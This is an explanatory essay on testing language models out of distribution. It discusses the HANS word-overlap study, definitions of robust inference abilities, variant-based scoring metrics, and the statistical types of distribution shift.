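# Testing language models on out-of-distribution data: defining robust inference abilities and building the datasets

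## What does it mean for a test to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures a machine-learning model on data that differ in some stated respect from its training data. In-distribution data come from the same source and collection process as the training data. The difference matters for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to classify, predict or write text. Such a model can answer thousands of unseen questions correctly and still fail on others that most people would find easy.

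### Training data, test data and random splits

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers fit a set of examples. Researchers then test the model on data they kept out of training. Traditionally, they get both sets through a random split, which means collecting one large set of examples, shuffling it and putting part of it aside. The test questions are then new to the model, but they come from the same writers as the training questions and have the same subjects and habits of wording. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

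Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that, for decades, researchers required little more than that a test set differ from the training set. Scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding models that scored very well on such tests but failed when the genre changed, the inputs grew longer, or someone phrased the same task slightly differently.

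When a dataset is split at random, any accidental regularity in the training examples also appears in the held-back examples, so relying on it doesn't lower a model's score. A random split is therefore a sound way to estimate performance on more data of the same kind, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

Safety researchers care about out-of-distribution performance because people approve a system based on tests and then use it on other inputs. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut traces many, but not all, safety failures to this change in inputs. He gives the example of networks that detected pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

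### What the distribution is

Take a model that sorts letters to a firm into complaints and other letters. Write x for a letter and y for its correct label. Then

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The left side, the joint distribution, is the probability of meeting a particular letter together with a particular label. p(x) is the probability of meeting that letter, whatever its label, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given the letter. If the firm starts selling in a new country, different letters arrive and p(x) changes. If it decides to count requests for a refund as complaints, p(y | x) changes, and a letter asking for a refund may now have a different correct label.

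A question can be new to the model and still be in distribution. Nearly every sentence in a random test set is new to the model, but it comes from the same distribution p(x, y) as the training data.

The phrase "training data" is ambiguous for language models because most of them learn in stages, and a test can resemble the data from one stage but differ from the data from another. Pretraining is the first stage, a long round of training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, often for one task. In prompting, the user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. This involves no training, because the model's parameters don't change.

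### HANS: a test built around a suspected shortcut

Much of the early work on this problem used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must classify the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradict it, or do neither, which is labeled "neutral". The standard training set was Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI), which has 392,702 examples. In one of them, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

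Now take this pair:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow. It would follow if the actor and the judge swapped places in the premise. A model that checks only for shared words will answer "entailment" in both cases and be right only in the second.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. To find out, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that targets three shortcuts. The broadest, word overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. A narrower version requires the words to appear consecutively, as "the actor danced"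 does in "The doctor near the actor danced". The narrowest requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, as "the artist slept" does in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. To limit other difficulties, they made all the sentences plausible, so a model cannot succeed by noticing absurd ones, and chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

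They tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical parse of each sentence. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from Google that was among the best available at the time. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, answer is entailment | HANS, answer is non-entailment: word overlap | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
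|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time on HANS. Its average over the six parts is about 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would score, although the model was not guessing. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), it got none right.

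People find HANS harder than MNLI, but it does not seem to be simply too hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% for the same kind of workers on MNLI. However, their accuracy on HANS was similar for both labels (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

The MNLI training data explain much of the result. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on the word "not". At the rate found in the full training set, a random test set of 10,000 pairs would include about seven that contradict the overlap shortcut, and a model could get all seven wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

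In the notation above, p(y | x) is the same in MNLI and HANS, because any given pair of sentences has the same correct label in both datasets once neutral and contradiction are merged. But p(x) differs, and this changes how well the cue predicts entailment. Among fully overlapping pairs, entailment is the correct label about 89% of the time in MNLI and exactly half the time in HANS.

To try to fix this, the researchers added 30,000 new pairs, built from the HANS templates, to the MNLI training set and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But HANS was no longer out of distribution for this model, which seems to have learned partly grammar and partly the templates. When the researchers left the passive sentences whose answer is entailment out of the added pairs, but kept the passives whose answer is non-entailment,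 BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. On another team's sentences about comparisons, which have a different vocabulary, the extra training raised accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%.

### How much a single result can bear

Out-of-distribution results from one fine-tuned BERT may not hold for another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the subject–object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%. Even with the same architecture and training data, a good in-distribution score did not predict how a model would behave out of distribution.

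Another worry about the original finding is that HANS sentences are artificial, so a model that defaulted to "entailment" on odd sentences would produce much the same results as one that relied on word overlap. Separating the two explanations requires changing the cue itself, preferably in ordinary text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this with examples from MNLI. One language model made small edits that removed a suspected cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second model checked the edits. The study then measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. It tested ten cues, including word overlap and negation, and the probability fell for nine of them in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a close relative. Retraining only the last layer of the classifiers, on examples balanced so that the confirmed cues no longer predicted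 the label, raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points.

This is fairly strong evidence for the shortcut explanation in BERT trained on MNLI. It isn't evidence about the large models of 2026, which are trained on far more text and are usually given such questions in a prompt.

### Why "different" is too loose

HANS is a clear case because its makers designed it to differ from the training data in a particular way. The common definition of OOD data requires much less. *Explanation Shift* (2023) counts new data as OOD if their inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, applies the term to any sample outside the in-distribution set. For a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs, this includes foxes, ducks and houses, as well as any breed of dog missing from the training pictures. The tutorial concedes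 that the definition is broad.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to defining OOD as a mere difference in distribution. They call the term ambiguous and warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Almost any two datasets differ in distribution. Last year's newspapers differ from this year's, and reviews of restaurants differ from reviews of hotels. If all of these differences count, then "the model does well out of distribution" may mean only that it still performed well after a change that nobody expected to affect it.

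Researchers working on OOD detection, where the task is to flag unfamiliar inputs, have already had trouble defining what counts as out of distribution. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticized the standard image datasets for being "arbitrarily different from training data" and noted that the best methods already scored almost perfectly on them. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) attributes both trivial benchmarks and benchmarks with practically undetectable examples to ambiguous definitions. With text, the kind of difference tested can determine which method performs best. Arora, Huang and He, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two families of detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. One family was consistently better when the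 background of the text changed and worse when the meaning changed, a pattern that a single result for "OOD text" would have hidden.

The loose definition is useful for building a system that flags any unfamiliar input, because the builder may not want to specify in advance what that input will be. The 2026 tutorial refines the definition by grading samples as near or far, according to their distance from the training data. But distance is a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. For example, "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" contain the same words but mean different things.

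For a test of ability, the label "out of distribution" is incomplete unless the tester also says which data the test data differ from and in what respect. Farquhar and Gal similarly distinguish four kinds of OOD data and offer a template for stating the scope of the shift studied. For HANS, the statement would be roughly that word overlap predicts entailment in the MNLI examples used for fine-tuning but not in HANS, while the language, the task and the main verbs stay the same. It should also mention that the HANS sentences are more uniform than natural ones.

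The statement holds only for models fine-tuned on MNLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six pretrained models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, all long since superseded, on HANS and four other NLI datasets, using prompts alone. The models did rather poorly on HANS without worked examples. One example in the prompt helped considerably, and the gains levelled off at about ten, but these examples came from HANS itself. The researchers also searched the pretraining text of two models they had trained themselves and found almost no overlap with HANS. Good scores are therefore unlikely to come from copying, but the search does not show that the constructions in HANS were rare in that text, or that models could have learned from it to rely on word overlap. Outsiders usually cannot check either point because, as Plaut notes, developers do not release the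 training data of most large language models.

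## Which inference abilities need a definition, and what would make one robust?

HANS tests one kind of inference and three cues that a model can use instead of making it. Many later benchmarks aim to test something much broader, usually "reasoning", a word that covers too much for a score to mean anything definite. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school word problems), 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH (competition mathematics), 59.1% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. The makers of all four present them as tests of reasoning. By the researchers' analysis, the hard part of OlymMATH requires more reasoning than the easy part. But GPQA requires less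 reasoning than the easy part and much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, so a model may fail there because it doesn't know some chemistry.

A right answer may not involve reasoning either. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof ("appeal to ignorance"). Answering it depends on remembering the term, because the term cannot be worked out from the question.

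Researchers also disagree about what would show that a model has learned a task. Hupkes and colleagues found that some require the model to handle new combinations of familiar parts, some require it to use language across many tasks, and others require it to cope with datasets that other people collected slightly differently. A model could meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

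### What a definition has to contain

A usable definition of an inference ability states what information the model gets and what kind of conclusion it must draw. It also specifies which changes to a question must leave the answer the same, which changes must alter it, and what score the model needs to pass.

Both lists of changes are necessary, those that preserve the right answer and those that alter it. A model that has memorized a question may fail when the question is reworded, but a model that always answers "yes" will fail only when a change makes "yes" wrong. An ability is robust if the model answers correctly across the whole stated range, including both kinds of change. The claim applies only within that range, so passing on two-sentence problems in English does not show that the ability is robust in Finnish or on fifty-sentence problems.

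### Where the list of abilities comes from

Researchers were sorting inferences by kind before they trained large language models. In the 1990s, the European research project FraCaS published 346 short problems, each with one or more premises and a question, and grouped them by linguistic phenomenon, starting with quantifiers such as "all" and "most". The GLUE collection later included a diagnostic set of NLI pairs tagged for phenomena such as negation, quantifiers and conditionals, so researchers could see where a model went wrong.

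Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this into a general method, CheckList. They borrowed it from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The tester draws up a grid. The rows are abilities, and the researchers suggest ten to start with, including negation, the order of events, who did what to whom, and simple logic. The columns are three kinds of test:

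- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples with known answers. A model that classifies the sentiment of reviews should label "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not matter. If a customer's tweet to an airline mentions Canada instead of Cuba, the predicted sentiment should stay the same.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should matter, and the tester says beforehand how. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

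The last two don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after the change. None of the three requires access to the model's training data, which is useful when the developer keeps it private.

In 2020, sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 19% to 54% of simple sentences like "The food is not poor" and on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Another result shows why a tester should test an ability in more than one way. RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. It never failed when a "not" made the questions different, as in "How can I become a biased person?" and "How can I become a person who is not biased?". But it failed on 89% of the pairs where a "not" and an opposite canceled out, such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative".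 A model that treated any "not" as a sign that the questions differed would produce this pattern, and a tester who ran only the first test would have concluded that RoBERTa handled negation perfectly.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the main source on combining parts and handling length, splits compositionality into five tests. Systematicity is recombining known parts and rules, and productivity is handling inputs longer than those in training. Substitutivity is giving the same output when a synonym replaces a word. The localism test checks whether a model works out small parts of an expression before larger ones, and the overgeneralization test checks whether it favors a rule or the exceptions during training.

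A model can have one of these abilities without another. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) illustrates systematicity with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example that anyone who knows the rules needed to understand "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". Its example of productivity is the prefix "super-", which gives "super-good", "super-super-good" and so on without end. Understanding "super-super-good" requires repeating one rule, whereas understanding "Mary loves John" requires putting known words into new roles. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) still uses all five tests except localism, which the design of its models already guarantees. It scores each model by multiplying its training accuracy by a factor that depends on the gap between training and test accuracy, so a model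 cannot score well by doing equally badly on both.

### Eight abilities

The examples in this table are illustrations, not items from the sources. Each comes with a small change that alters the right answer.

| Ability | Example and right answer | Change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Using negation, quantifiers and conditionals | If the shop is open, the sign is lit. The sign is not lit. Is the shop open? No. | "The sign is lit." Now one cannot tell. |
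| Combining known parts in new ways | "Jump" means J, "jump twice" means JJ and "walk" means W. What does "walk twice" mean? WW. | Ask about "walk". The answer is W. |
| Carrying out more steps than were seen | After training on chains of up to three comparisons: Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, and so on for ten people. Is Ann taller than the tenth? Yes. | Reverse one comparison. Now one cannot tell. |
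| Reasoning from a text that conflicts with remembered facts | A story says that the capital of France is Lyon. In the story, what is the capital? Lyon. | The story says Lille. |
| Ignoring irrelevant material | Eva buys four apples and three pears. Two of the pears are small. How many pieces of fruit does she buy? Seven. | She buys two more pears. The answer is nine. |
| Choosing the strategy a problem calls for | A price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. Is it back where it started? No. | It rises by $10 and then falls by $10. Yes. |
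| Withdrawing a conclusion on new information | Birds usually fly, and Pip is a bird. Does Pip probably fly? Yes. | Pip is a penguin. No. |
| Recognizing that nothing follows | All the nurses are trained. Kim is trained. Is Kim a nurse? One cannot tell. | "Only nurses are trained." Yes. |

FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set are the sources for negation, quantifiers, conditionals and the "cannot tell" cases. CheckList's robustness tests are the source for irrelevant material, and *Compositionality decomposed* is the source for combination and length. None of them has a heading for conflicts with remembered facts, choosing a strategy or withdrawing a conclusion. Conflicts with remembered facts matter more for a large pretrained model than they did for a classifier trained on one dataset, because the pretrained model has learned many facts and answers to familiar puzzles, and may repeat them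 when the text requires a different answer. Researchers test for this with fictitious documents and altered riddles.

Behavior that helps a model on one of these abilities can hurt it on another. A model that disregarded every added sentence would do very well at ignoring irrelevant material but very badly at withdrawing conclusions. A model that often answers "one cannot tell" will look good at recognizing that nothing follows, unless the test includes enough questions where something does. Testing any of these abilities on its own is therefore risky.

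### One definition in full

Take the chain "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The definition starts with the inference: given two premises and a proposed conclusion, the model must decide whether the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. The base item, the original question that the tester then varies, could be this:

*All the red boxes are heavy. All the heavy boxes are locked. Does it follow that all the red boxes are locked?*

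The answer is yes. Seven variants of it follow.

| What changes | Variant | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | All the night trains are full. All the full trains are late. So all the night trains are late. | Yes |
| Names | All wugs are daxes. All daxes are feps. So all wugs are feps. | Yes |
| Believability | All whales are fish. All fish have scales. So all whales have scales. | Yes |
| Order of the premises | All the heavy boxes are locked. All the red boxes are heavy. So all the red boxes are locked. | Yes |
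| "All" to "some" in the first premise | Some of the red boxes are heavy. All the heavy boxes are locked. So all the red boxes are locked. | No |
| "All" to "some" in the second premise | All the red boxes are heavy. Some of the heavy boxes are locked. So all the red boxes are locked. | No |
| Order of the terms in the second premise | All the red boxes are heavy. All the locked boxes are heavy. So all the red boxes are locked. | No |

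A definition that said only "the answer must not depend on order" would be wrong. Swapping the two premises doesn't affect the inference, but swapping "heavy" and "locked" inside a premise makes it invalid, even though the words stay almost the same.

The test needs both believable and unbelievable conclusions that follow from their premises, and both kinds that don't. For example, "All roses are plants, some plants have thorns, so all roses have thorns" has a believable conclusion that doesn't follow. If every unbelievable conclusion followed and every believable one didn't, a model could succeed by answering the opposite of what it believes.

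Changing "all" to "some" in the conclusion can make the correct answer depend on which logic the tester uses. In traditional logic, if all the red boxes are locked, then some of them are locked. In modern logic, this follows only if there are any red boxes, because "all the red boxes are locked" counts as true when there are none. The tester should either say that red boxes exist or leave the variant out.

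The definition also has to specify what it doesn't cover. Here that could be other languages, longer chains of inference (which belong to the ability to carry out more steps) and premises buried in a long document.

The definition also needs a pass mark. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) argues that a single mistake is a bug in ordinary software but not in a machine-learning model, because such models learn from examples and developers expect them to err occasionally. It therefore recommends measuring how often a model fails at a specified behavior. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. Getting one syllogism in fifty wrong may be acceptable for a tutor, but probably not for a program that checks contracts.

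A pass mark should also specify how many times the model attempts each question, since language models often give different answers on different attempts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. If the second model's successes add up to 24 of the 40 attempts, both models have a pass rate of 60%, even though only the first solves any task reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds such differences into its definition of capability. It treats a task as beyond a model when the chance of success is below about 2.3%, and as within its capability only when the chance is high enough to rule out lucky guesses. Results on the tasks in between are unstable.

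### Scoring the variants

Let N be the number of base items. For each base item i, let S_i be the set of versions with the same meaning, including the original, and let D_i be the set of versions whose correct answer differs from the original's. For the boxes, only the versions with reordered premises strictly have the same meaning as the original, but S_i can also include those with new topics and names here because they keep the logical form and the answer. Let f(v) be the model's answer to version v and y(v) the correct answer. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

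consistency = (1/N) Σ_i [f(v) is equivalent for all v in S_i]

all-variant accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i [f(v) = y(v) for all v in S_i and D_i]

"Equivalent" answers can differ in harmless ways, such as "7" and "seven". Consistency can mislead because it doesn't depend on the correct answer. Suppose a test has four base items, each with three versions whose answer is "yes" and one altered version whose answer is "no", making 16 questions.

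| What the model does | Ordinary accuracy | Consistency | All-variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "no" | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes one mistake per item, on a "yes" version | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Gets three items fully right and one fully wrong | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent but wrong on three out of four questions. Three of the models have the same ordinary accuracy, but only one can draw the inference reliably on any item. Experiments are needed to determine how closely consistency and accuracy correlate in real models.

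All-variant accuracy gives almost no credit for guessing. A model that guesses at random between two answers has one chance in 256 of getting all eight versions of the boxes problem right. But the score also falls as the tester adds variants, even if the model stays the same. If a model answers each version correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets all of them right on about 66% of items with eight versions and 36% of items with twenty. Zhou and colleagues describe the same effect in benchmarks that pack ten easy sums into one question and accept only a perfect answer, which makes the question harder even though each sum is still easy. An all-variant score therefore means little without the number of variants, and it is best to report ordinary accuracy beside it.

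### Success when a model is "trying"

These scores measure what a model did. Whether they also show that it has an ability depends on what an ability is, a question philosophers were debating about people long before they applied it to machines.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the idea that people are able to do what they would succeed at if they tried. They imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may still lack the ability to detect forgeries, perhaps because he has seen all these vases before and remembers the labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Conversely, a real expert may fail in bad light.

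A language model need not literally try to do anything, so Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a test of its outputs. An output counts as aimed at a task if it changes when the tester makes a relevant change to the input and stays the same when the tester makes an irrelevant one. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still correct, but it would also be 57 for 24 + 34, so it is not evidence that the model is adding.

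Their protocol for testing a model has five steps. The tester

1. writes many questions for the ability;
2. chooses several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts;
3. runs every question under each set;
4. discards the outputs that fail the test for "trying";
5. credits the model with the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

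This account is strongest in its treatment of failure. On Harding and Sharadin's view, a failure to generalize does not prove that a model failed to learn the intended task, because the same model may succeed with a better prompt, as Kevin may in better light. Adding one example to the prompt considerably raised some models' scores on HANS. Testers should therefore make a serious effort to find conditions in which a model succeeds before they say it lacks an ability. Hupkes and colleagues describe a line of research that instead takes a failure to generalize as proof that the model did not learn the task.

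A more direct way to find out why a model failed is to give it the answers to the preliminary tasks. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's success on a task without those answers, with correct ones, and with false ones. For the boxes problem in a long document, the tester could give the model the two premises. If it then succeeds, its difficulty was in finding the premises, not in reasoning from them.

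Discarding outputs is harder to justify when testing for robustness. Suppose a model answers 100 chain problems and a rewording changes its answer on 70 of them. The protocol discards those 70. If the model gets 29 of the remaining 30 right, its success rate is 97%, even though it is not robust. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when few outputs remain, and they warn against ability claims based on a narrow range of questions. But for someone who will use the model on questions in any wording, the 70 discarded cases are the main finding, so a robustness test should include them in the score.

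They name other limits. For some abilities, such as translation, there may be no irrelevant changes to the input. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memory. And no test of outputs can separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, so they say researchers may have to look inside the model.

### Levels of demand

Zhou and colleagues treat an ability as a quantity that a tester estimates by comparing a model's successes with what each question demands. They define 18 scales for these demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. The levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so level 4 corresponds to one person in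 a thousand, though they have not yet calibrated this against data. They also measure how hard it is to guess the answer.

The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each one on every scale. On samples that five of the study's own authors also rated, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus, at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1, and measured how each model's success rate fell as the demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

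In an earlier version of the study, released under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain how ability differs from accuracy. On questions that mainly demand knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability.

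The ratings also show that benchmarks match their labels only loosely. The researchers counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions make substantial and varied demands on that ability, and as specific if they demand little of any other. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. A civil service exam that its makers describe as a test of logical reasoning was sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences instead.

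To test whether the scales predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 19 ratings alone. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text, one based on stored word representations and the other a fine-tuned Llama model. The figures below give the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They are averages across language models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

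| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | much larger drop | much larger drop |

The estimated probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of 0.01 on the same tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy, which benchmarks normally publish, scores 0.5 in this comparison because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

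This is good evidence that what the ratings measure carries over from one benchmark to another. But although the new tasks were new to the predictor, the language models may have seen similar questions in pretraining, so the study doesn't show that the models themselves generalize. The predictions also got noticeably worse on new benchmarks for reasoning models such as o1, with drops of 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models, and models have become much stronger since.

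The scales are also too coarse to capture the changes that matter most in a robustness test. The boxes problem would probably get nearly the same ratings with "all" as with "some", so a predictor that uses only ratings would give both versions nearly the same chance of success. But a model that always answers "yes" gets the "all" version right and the "some" version wrong. BERT behaved much like that on HANS, where the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong look about equally demanding. Ratings like these are more useful for checking that two sets of questions are equally hard before attributing a drop in score to a change of topic or wording.

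### Looking at the steps

Nwadike and colleagues argue that no collection of answers is enough. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between two sets of concepts through intermediate ones, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. They distinguish reasoning from memorization, which is retrieving a text seen before, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering by learned association. For example, a model asked where Sammy would go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" by association, without searching.

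Nwadike and colleagues conclude that the natural thing to examine is the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes down as it works, partly because of how language models work. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. A search may need any number of steps, so a model generally cannot complete a search within the computation for a single token. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can continue for as long as the problem requires.

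They rank evidence for reasoning by strength. At Level 0 a study reports only whether answers are correct. At Level 1 it also shows the steps but doesn't check them. At Level 2 it checks each step, preferably with a program that verifies the arithmetic or the proof. If there are N problems, problem j has T_j steps, and v_jt is 1 when step t is valid and 0 otherwise, two scores follow:

step validity rate = (1/N) Σ_j (1/T_j) Σ_t v_jt

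verified solution rate = (1/N) Σ_j Π_t v_jt

The verified solution rate counts a solution only if every step is valid, just as all-variant accuracy counts a problem only if every variant is answered correctly. A ten-step solution with one bad step therefore contributes nothing to the verified solution rate, although it contributes 0.9 to the step validity rate.

A model's written steps may not be what produced its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which answers often stayed the same after researchers paraphrased the steps, cut them short or inserted errors. They argue for measuring this problem rather than giving up on traces. If a tester changes an intermediate number and the final answer changes accordingly, the model was probably using that number. This is reasonable, but it means that until someone has run that check, even a flawless trace is only weak evidence of how the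 model reached its answer.

How much we learn from the steps also depends on the problem. The problem with two premises about boxes requires hardly any search, and the variants already show whether the model is sensitive to "all" and "some". In the height example with ten people, a yes-or-no answer carries very little information, but the steps can show whether the model followed every comparison or skipped to the end.

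The accounts disagree most clearly about a model that answers every variant correctly but writes down faulty steps. The model has the ability by Harding and Sharadin's behavioral test, and Zhou and colleagues would give it a high score. Nwadike and colleagues would not accept the answers as proof of reasoning. If a test is meant to predict what a model will do when its inputs change, the answers to the variants are more direct evidence than the steps. But no list of variants is complete, and faulty steps are a good reason to suspect that the model would fail on some variant the tester left out.

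## How can datasets be sorted by type of shift?

One out-of-distribution test may switch a model from film reviews to book reviews, and another may change a detail of a famous riddle. A model could easily pass the first and fail the second. Researchers need to sort such tests to compare them and to see which kinds nobody has run, but they disagree about how. Some sort them by which probabilities change, some by how the data came about, and some by which features of the text are new or misleading.

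### Covariate, concept, label and full shift

The statistical types use the earlier formula p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) and its equivalent, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y). Here p(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and p(x | y) is how likely a particular input is among those with that answer.

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews gets book reviews, but "beautifully written" is praise in both.
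- Concept shift: p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Complaints rise from 10% to 40% of the letters a firm receives, but complaints read as they did before, and so do the other letters.
- Full shift: p(x) and p(y | x) both change. A classifier trained on software reviews gets mascara reviews, which mention lashes instead of laptops and use "it doesn't run" as praise.

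Label shift can change a model's score even if its error rate on each kind of letter stays the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other letters. When complaints make up 10% of the mail, only half of the flagged letters are complaints (9 out of 18 in every 100 letters). When complaints make up 40%, the share is 86% (36 out of 42).

Researchers use "label shift" in two senses. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y | x), which they note others call concept shift. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use it for a change in p(y), as in the complaints example. When they assume "no label shift", they mean that each answer is as frequent in the test as in training. A reader used to the first sense would take this to mean that the correct answer to each input stays the same.

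A real dataset rarely fits just one type. HANS is a covariate shift for a model trained on MNLI, but half of its pairs are labeled entailment, compared with about a third of MNLI's, so p(y) changes too. Moving from software reviews to mascara reviews is a concept shift for the phrase "it doesn't run" and a full shift for the reviews as a whole. Hupkes and colleagues would normally classify it as a covariate shift, because they assume that type whenever the domain changes and the task doesn't. They concede that the actual difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible to estimate, so the statistical type of a shift in natural text is mostly a judgment about the task.

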